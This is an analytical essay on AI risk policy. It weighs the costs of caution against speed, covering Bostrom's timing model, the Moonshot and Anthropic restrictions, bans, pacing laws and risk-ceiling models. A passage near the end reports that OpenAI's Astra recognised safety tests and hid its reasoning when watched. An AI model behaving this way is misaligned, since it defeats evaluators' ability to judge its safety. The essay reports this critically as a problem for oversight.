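False alarms can damage the credibility of the people who raise them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that if a pause in AI development came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one that mattered. He also suggests that if people ignored warnings and no catastrophe followed, they might stop listening to whoever had given them. He offers no data for either possibility. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it in November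 after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics still cite this, though it is hard to tell whether it changed anyone's mind. Weather forecasting provides better evidence: in 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where more of the recent warnings had been false alarms.

Finally, a cautious developer may lose ground to a careless one. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) quotes an AISI estimate that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on 70 tests of narrow hacking skills as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. This gap limits how long one company's restraint can keep an ability out of circulation, but it doesn't show that restraint helped others catch up.

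Most of the harm done by overly cautious assumptions is hard to see. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can count the innovations people never pursued, whereas everyone would notice a disaster. This is a reason to expect officials to underestimate the harm. Because it can't be counted, opponents of a rule can also claim almost any figure for the harm it does.

### Two cases from 2026

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model whose hacking ability it had deliberately reduced. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found that hacking material had entered two stages of training, and removed it from both while keeping the general coding tasks. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5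 percent for a similar version trained without these precautions. It was still far better at hacking than the previous model, which had scored 33 percent, according to The Next Web.

The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. How much that matters depends on the user's goal. If an attack required ten such tasks in a row, with independent outcomes and only one try at each, the chance of completing it would fall from 37 to 12 percent. But an attacker who could get in through any one of three flaws would still succeed 99.3 percent of the time, down from 99.9. A defender who wants to find every flaw would miss twice as many. So the filter may have hurt some defenders more than some attackers, although the test combines finding flaws with exploiting them, and defenders mostly need to find them.

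Much of the loss fell on those defenders. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports Moonshot's view that open-weight models help more organisations check their software, including old systems that get little attention. In return, the model that Moonshot released, which nobody can recall, is less useful for hacking. The developer of a closed model can add filters later, but people who have downloaded a model can remove its filters. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI, which calls the growing hacking ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Moonshot can put the material back into its next model if the precaution proves unnecessary, but it could not have withdrawn a model that proved too dangerous. This difference makes a modest loss of usefulness easier to justify.

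There is also little time to check an open model before it spreads. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the previous model, which Moonshot released on 16 July and planned to make downloadable by 27 July. That left outsiders 11 days to test it before the company lost control of it.

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of removing an ability from it. In April 2026 it gave the model only to selected organisations, so they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations had about two months' head start over the public. AISI's estimate implies that open-weight models might match Mythos Preview between August and November. They could take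 longer, because Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend at writing exploits.

Anthropic gave up sales by restricting access to the model, and everyone it left out had to wait. Small organisations with no security staff may have been the least likely to be chosen, even though they may have needed the model most. The restriction allowed time to fix flaws, but nobody has shown how many attacks the fixes prevented.

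Both companies had measured the ability they were worried about, rather than assuming unlimited power. These cases are therefore evidence of what is lost when a developer withholds a real ability, but only weak evidence of the harm done by fearing one that doesn't exist. Moonshot's decision is also slight evidence against the idea that restraint always lets careless rivals take the lead. American critics often cast Chinese open-weight developers as those rivals, but Moonshot is such a developer and voluntarily gave up some performance.

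### Bostrom's case for speed

Bostrom's paper contains the most detailed argument that caution about superintelligence could be very harmful. He compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, whereas many people compare it to Russian roulette. He chooses surgery because everyone alive today will die of something if nothing changes.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. A superintelligence that goes well would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, for as long as they live. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

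(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97 percent. The limit depends almost entirely on how much the superintelligence could improve people's health. If it could add only 20 years, the condition becomes (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit falls to about 33 percent.

| Years of life the superintelligence adds | Highest risk of extinction worth taking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 11% |
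| 20 | 33% |
| 40 | 50% |
| 1,360 | 97% |

An estimator would also put a probability on the cure. If the superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of extending life to 1,400 years and a 90 percent chance of adding nothing, life expectancy after a safe launch is 176 years and the limit is 77 percent. Even a 1 percent chance of the cure gives a limit of 25 percent. With a chance that small, the argument resembles Pascal's mugging, but it favours launching sooner.

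Bostrom doesn't conclude that people should launch at once, because waiting may make the launch safer. In his timing model, the risk starts at p₀ and shrinks at a rate r, so after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). People die at a rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. The best time to launch is

t = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The table applies this formula to an initial risk of 20 percent, once with Bostrom's 1,400 years and once with the more modest 60.

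| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay if people would live 1,400 years | Best delay if they would live 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 10.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.1 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Delay is pointless if safety research achieves almost nothing, and only a short delay is worthwhile if it solves the problem quickly. Between these extremes, doubts about the cure can make a much longer delay worthwhile. In the second row, they lengthen it from months to more than a decade.

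In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can test it. He therefore favours building the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Tests make the pause more useful because developers can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

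### What a year's delay has to buy

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76 percent of the 8.2 billion people alive. If a superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, delaying it by a year would save more lives than it lost, on average, only if the delay lowered the probability of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. This counts only people alive now. If the superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold falls to 0.076 points.

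Suppose a year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. If the risk is 20 percent, the year removes 2 percentage points, well above what is needed to justify the delay even if the superintelligence would end death altogether. If the risk is 5 percent, the year removes 0.5 percentage points. That is too little to justify delaying a system that would prevent every death, but over six times what is needed to justify delaying one that would prevent a tenth of them.

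The break-even figure also reveals a problem with Bostrom's timing model. The model assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, which gives them 40 more years on average. The actual rate is only 0.76 percent, because most people are young or middle-aged and most deaths are decades away. The model therefore more than triples the deaths from a short delay. The true rate would rise as today's population aged, but if it stayed between 0.76 and 1 percent, the best delay in the eight-month case would be roughly nine to eleven years. Bostrom's general point holds, since people would still die during the wait, but his preference for short delays is much less well supported than his tables suggest.

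### Doubts about ability cut both ways

Estimates of a superintelligence's risks and benefits should assume the same level of capability. People who dismiss the danger because they doubt that any mind could be powerful enough to defeat humanity should be equally doubtful that a superintelligence could abolish ageing. If it couldn't, we would also lose much less by delaying it.

However, a system could become able to cause a catastrophe years before it could add even 20 years to people's lives. A cure for ageing has to work in billions of bodies and will probably need long trials, while somebody who releases a dangerous virus needs nobody's approval. In the years between, the risk would be high and people would lose little by waiting.

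People who assume the worst have the opposite difficulty, because by their own rule a superintelligence could cure ageing, and they must then count in full the deaths from ageing that each year of delay would allow. They can reply that the rule is only for safety, just as an engineer designing a bridge assumes heavy traffic and weak steel without believing that both are likely. That is a good way to design a bridge, but a council deciding whether to build it needs realistic estimates of how many people would use it.

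### Future generations and consent

Bostrom's model counts only people who are already alive. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this startling because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to persuade people that the far future matters. When the model also counts a quadrillion future lives that extinction would prevent, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by six in 100 million. That threshold is more than 100,000 times lower than when the model counts only people alive today. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if future people count.

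He has replied to critics that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people as the whole of morality. He thinks it could be part of a more complicated view, and that working out what each part implies is useful. He adds that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. That seems true, but a government can care much more about the living and still care whether anyone comes after them.

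Häggström also doubts that people want what is good for them according to the model. He expects that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom does try a version in which each extra year of life counts for less than the one before, and it lengthens the delays only somewhat. He also thinks people's concern for their families roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. This leaves out people who simply want humanity to continue.

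The surgery comparison is weakest on consent, because a patient decides only about their own operation, while whoever launches a superintelligence decides for everyone. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old, who can wait for a safer one. Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. A long pause would also impose deaths on people who hadn't agreed to it, so a vote would have to cover both launching and pausing.

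Häggström's last complaint is that Bostrom can promote speed and then, when challenged, say that he was only doing a calculation. The paper does say that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and it lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong, including secret programmes and a ban that never ends. But "swift to harbor" sounds like advice, and policymakers are more likely to remember it than the assumptions behind it.

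### Leaving some risks for later

In Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues try to avoid the costs of excessive caution by deferring some risks. They describe an "evidence dilemma": developers can't wait for a catastrophe before acting to prevent it, but precautions designed with little evidence are more likely to be useless or harmful. For each risk, Shah and colleagues therefore either work on safeguards now or wait until they know more about the ability behind it.

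They prepare for an ability if they can foresee how it would arise. This includes systems that match the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and systems that speed up AI research. They defer the risks of an AI that edits its own internal parameters, an AI whose goals shift as it learns new concepts while running, and superintelligence in general. They write that their approach does not need to withstand "arbitrarily capable AI systems", which comes close to directly rejecting the omnipotence test.

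Deferring a risk is safe only if there is enough warning before it arrives, so the plan depends on gradual progress. Shah and colleagues assume that general ability won't jump suddenly when computing power, data and research effort grow steadily. The plan can still work if there are some surprises, provided they are not too large, frequent or general. A model that suddenly became good at one narrow task would probably still lack other abilities needed to do severe harm.

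The evidence for this assumption is fairly good. One study predicted scores on broad tests to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computing power. Sudden jumps are more common on single tasks, but Shah and colleagues searched for cases where a model went straight from guessing to over 90 percent and found only a few. The two they describe each followed a roughly tenfold increase in computing power. They acknowledge one exception, which is that if somebody outside the company discovered a much better way to use a model already on sale, many people could gain new abilities overnight that nobody had tested for.

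Gradual progress can still be fast. The assumption is that ability grows gradually relative to the resources that go into AI, not relative to time, and those resources could grow very quickly once AI does most of the research. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to develop and the first signs of a danger appear 24 months before the danger itself. If progress doubles in speed, the warning shrinks to 12 months and the safeguard arrives six months late, unless AI speeds up safety research too. Shah and colleagues expect it to, at least at first, because both kinds of research involve many of the same tasks.

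One of their reasons for putting off the problem of shifting goals has already weakened. They said AI was poor at learning new concepts from a few examples, and cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. By February 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85 percent on a harder version of those puzzles and Claude Opus 4.6 about 70 percent. It is unclear how much of this reflects skill at abstract reasoning. But a developer that defers a risk because of a particular weakness in AI should reconsider when that weakness starts to disappear, which in this case took less than a year.

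## How the two stances rank policies

By late 2026, people who agreed that a superintelligence could be dangerous were recommending different policies. Some wanted governments to ban it, and some wanted laws to slow its development. The head of Anthropic announced a short voluntary delay and asked for regulation, while others wanted to make society better able to cope with AI. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do.

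### An international ban

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They want a treaty that stops every country from building one and has inspectors monitor anyone with more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for a ban is close to a pure worst-case argument. It holds that an opponent much smarter than us would get past any safeguard we could devise, and that we wouldn't get a second try. Evidence about a single ability therefore makes little difference. Proof that an AI couldn't design a protein factory, for example, would rule out only one of many ways it could defeat us. Testing safeguards on weaker models wouldn't help much either, because they expect the safeguards to fail once the AI is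 much smarter than its overseers. A ban would become less attractive if somebody found a design that stays safe whatever the AI can do, or showed that abilities level off while people can still contain the system.

An estimator can also support a ban if the risk is high enough. To break even, a ten-year ban would have to lower the risk of extinction by roughly 7.6 percentage points, or 0.76 points for each year of delay. Someone who puts the risk at 75 percent needs the ban to remove only about a tenth of it. For someone who puts it at 5 percent, the ban would lose more lives than it saved even if it removed all the risk, unless they also count future generations or expect fewer medical benefits.

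Without a treaty, fear of a catastrophe may not be enough to stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models two rivals who would both suffer if either one's AI went wrong. In a simplified version, going first brings a benefit V, and whoever deploys creates a probability p of a catastrophe that causes each rival a loss of D. If the rival will deploy anyway, going first is worth V − pD and waiting is worth −pD, so going first is better by V, however large D is. But this assumes that the rival won't wait, which is what a treaty is meant to change. Tan cites an earlier study in which fear of a catastrophe can sustain cooperation if the rivals agree before the race begins.

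Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a US law that would permanently ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). By Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning, a ban in one country would only delay the outcome, which would be the same no matter who built the system.

### Slowing development by law

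The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, would rather control the speed of development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, sets out four options for the US government:

1. Pause all work on improving the most capable models, and have companies use their computing power to serve customers.
2. Require minimum shares of computing power for certain uses, such as 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research.
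3. Let companies use only models that are at least nine months old to help with AI research.
4. Set a risk ceiling. Each company would have to keep the existential risk it creates below, for example, 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors.

Auditors could enforce the first three without estimating what any model can do, because they would only need to check how a company uses its computers and models. The fourth depends entirely on estimates. In August the group thought a risk ceiling would be the best option if governments implemented it well, because a company could meet it by making its AI safer as well as by slowing down.

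A monthly ceiling allows more total risk than it seems to. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk every month, the total reaches 40 percent after 17 months and about 60 percent after 30. The AI Futures Project calls its threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with the far stricter limit for aircraft. It chose the figure as an example of what the US might achieve alone without losing its lead to China.

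The group has since become more pessimistic. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate a slowdown with China. At least for now, he also prefers caps on the computing power used for AI research to rules that tie progress to proof of safety. The group's international plan includes a pause of a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed.

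Evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research would change the ranking of these options. The nine-month rule would slow progress considerably if AI helps a great deal, but would have almost no drawbacks or benefits if it helps very little.

### Amodei's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei argued that AI companies must slow down enough for safety work to keep up. In a second essay on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He still opposes a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he considers six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

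Anthropic is postponing one training run while the rest of its research continues. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. If it did this throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects AI would take over AI research about two weeks later. Amodei wants a law that makes every company wait 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the same milestone by about two months.

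These figures measure lost time but not how much safer Anthropic makes the model during the six weeks, and outsiders may never find that out. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can check the new one.

Amodei assumes that careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that he asserts this without really arguing for it. Amodei's position is probabilistic because it depends on how much good safeguards reduce the risk, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. If the best safeguards repeatedly failed as models improved, he ought to move towards a pause, while evidence that they still worked on much more capable models would strengthen his case.

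### Resilience first

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan defend a fourth approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They prioritise reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence.

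This approach is compatible with a high estimate of what AI can do, but it requires that abilities take time to cause harm, so that people can respond. Such a delay is plausible for an AI that a hospital has to approve, buy and learn to use, but less so for one that breaks into computers without anyone's permission. If AI agents began to manage open-ended projects for months without help, or caused serious harm faster than institutions could react, slowing development would look more urgent than resilience.

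### Can a government promise both safety and speed?

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator could promise both a ceiling on each month's risk of catastrophe and a deadline for each milestone in AI development. The deadline allows a delay of at most a year, so that a rival can't take the lead. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much protection safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

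Gan's model starts with an AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with one that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The hazard, or rate at which a catastrophe would strike, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The term h is the danger of operating a model, which adds up over time, and k is the danger of each step to a stronger model, which adds up with progress. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so people spend longer operating dangerous models. A steady slower pace therefore makes a catastrophe more likely unless people use the extra time to learn something about safety.

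The regulator doesn't know how productive safety research is, so both promises have to hold at the lowest productivity it can't rule out. The regulator assumes the worst about productivity and uses probabilities for the rest. Gan measures productivity against a "fitted" value, at which a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

The minimum productivity comes from four steps:

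1. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, enough to make a catastrophe 94 percent likely within a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, about 57 times lower.
2. Reducing the hazard by a factor of 57 means halving it about 5.8 times.
3. If the company puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity. The whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months.
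4. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, which makes 30. If safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 57 percent, as productive as the fitted value, no policy can keep both promises.

Even 57 percent may not be enough, because the company also needs computing power to develop its models. Gan therefore looks for a plan that would definitely work. The company does only safety research for a year, then follows its original development schedule a year late. Its computing power doubles every six months, so by then the same development takes an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and the rest can go to more safety research. This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the fitted value. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work.

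At 69 percent, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. It gives up 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. This loss is spread very unevenly, since customers get no services for the first 30 months. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, the version of the plan that gives up the least would lose only 4.1 percent of that value and, at the fitted value, leave about the same risk. Better evidence about safety research would therefore be very valuable to customers as well as to the regulator.

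The comparison with 75 percent slightly understates the plan's benefit, because that figure assumes the fitted productivity of safety research. If the research were only half as productive, the risk at full speed would be 93.5 percent.

A ceiling is much weaker without a good plan for meeting it. A company that stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. In one set of simulations, safety research had a quarter of the fitted productivity and the company slowed down just enough to obey the ceiling. Development took up to 52 months longer, and the total risk rose by 20 percentage points because the company faced a smaller monthly risk for much longer.

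The fourth step also shows how a longer delay would help. The table repeats the calculation for other deadlines. Its figures are minimums, so a real plan would need somewhat higher productivity.

| Longest delay allowed | Lowest productivity at which both promises might hold |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 72% of the fitted value |
| 1 year | 57% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 10 years | 12% |

Gan's model helps explain why the four programmes differ. If safety research on a superintelligence might achieve almost nothing, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, no deadline is long enough and a ban is the natural choice. Amodei thinks today's models have made safety research far more productive, so a delay of a year or two could achieve a lot. Lifland expects the work to take many years, longer than America's lead, so he wants an agreement with China. Kapoor and colleagues would probably question the assumption that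 danger rises so steeply with capability.

### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, which it offered as an example:

- Development from the first milestone to the last would take 18 months at full speed.
- The risk of catastrophe at full speed would be 75 percent.
- A risk ceiling could reduce that to about 40 percent.
- A rival would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.
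- There are three leading companies.

Gan calculated the fitted productivity from the fall from 75 to 40 percent, assuming that the ceiling would work like a year's pause at the start, so it isn't a measurement either. The growth rate of computing power has better support, because the amount used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

Gan also cites much lower estimates of the risk. A forecasting group put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers gave medians of 5 to 10 percent. These figures leave the 57 and 69 percent thresholds unchanged, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If development took 36 months at full speed, the thresholds would fall to 50 and 59 percent, but the plan would reduce services over five years by 43 percent instead of 13.

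The plan also relies on early safety research still working on later models. This is the assumption that people who fear the worst are most likely to reject. If half of that knowledge became useless, the plan would need productivity slightly above the fitted value.

The estimate of a year's lead has some independent support. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are about 6 to 7 months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. An American slowdown would give them less to copy, so the lead might shrink more slowly than people expect.

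### Who would measure a risk ceiling?

The AI Futures Project would give several outside organisations the same access as a company's employees. Each would estimate the company's risk over a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of the estimates. If the assessors disagreed widely, whether the company had to slow down could depend on the choice between a mean and a median.

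It would be hard to learn from experience who was right. If three companies each ran a 1 percent monthly risk of catastrophe for a year, there would still be a 70 percent chance of no catastrophe. At 0.1 percent, the chance would be 96 percent. A year without a catastrophe is therefore only weak evidence that the companies are meeting the ceiling, and evidence from an actual catastrophe would come too late to be useful.

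Direct tests are also becoming less reliable. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) says OpenAI's Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Under a ceiling, somebody would have had to express that doubt as a number. An assessor who assumed the worst would have refused permission, but one who estimated probabilities might have allowed the release if Astra seemed too weak to escape human control.

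Few organisations could do this work. In Schneider, Lambert and Sun's *ModelTalk*, Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier of AI, and the discussion describes METR as having a near-monopoly on trust. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has about $10 million. The AI Futures Project accepts that companies would press assessors for low figures, and that a government could use a subjective rating to punish a company it disliked. Rules on computing power control the risk less directly, but their main advantage is that the number of chips a company used for research is much harder to dispute.

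### What the law assumes

The EU's AI Act combines the two stances. If a company uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a general-purpose model, the law presumes that the model is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk" unless the company shows otherwise. The developer therefore has the burden of proof, as in worst-case reasoning, but the Act uses the amount of training computation as a proxy for ability. It defines risk in terms of probability and severity. The company must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but the Act sets no maximum probability of catastrophe.

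Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption puts internal testing outside the law. That would be a serious gap, because a superintelligence might be most dangerous before anyone tried to sell it.

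The US has no comparable law. According to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release. Participation is voluntary, and companies still decide what to build and when to release it, so the rules let them go ahead with a model even if nobody knows what it can do.

In practice, officials have sometimes been much stricter. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks, so no public rule sets how much evidence of danger or of safety is enough.

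The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* calls for a clear threshold to keep officials from using such powers arbitrarily. It points to a draft bill from Anthropic that defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition specifies how large the harm must be but not how likely. An official who assumed the worst could apply it to almost any highly capable model.

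One proposal would require CAISI to test models before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that CAISI couldn't block a release under it, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The rule would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. Amodei would let the government block both releases and internal training, though a bill that strong may not become law soon. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could win the 60 Senate votes it needs to proceed, but probably not the 67 needed to override a veto.

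### Where the two stances agree

Some policies make sense under both stances because they cost little if the danger is small and help a lot if it is large. These include better protection against model theft, access for independent evaluators, reporting of serious incidents, legal protection for whistleblowers, and research into how well safety methods carry over to stronger models. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for measures that are cheap or clearly useful even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous. Their list includes stronger government expertise, greater resilience, and technology that would let rival countries check each other's compliance with an agreement.

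Preparing to slow down also has wide support. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, so people could sign without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

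A waiting period before companies use new models for AI research could also appeal to both sides, because it would slow research only slightly unless AI speeds research up a lot, and nobody has to estimate the speed-up in advance. Someone who assumes the worst would want a longer wait and wouldn't consider it enough by itself.

The two stances differ on when to use stronger measures. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose avoiding heavy regulation for now while governments build the capacity to regulate well later. That is sensible if there will be enough warning before dangerous abilities appear. A worst-case analyst won't rely on such a warning, and so wants stronger measures in place before anyone knows whether they are necessary.

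They also disagree about whether any risk ceiling is acceptable. An estimator can accept a 1 percent monthly risk if every realistic alternative, including letting a less careful rival take the lead, is worse. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the 1 percent figure because they don't think anyone can know that the risk from a superintelligence is that low.
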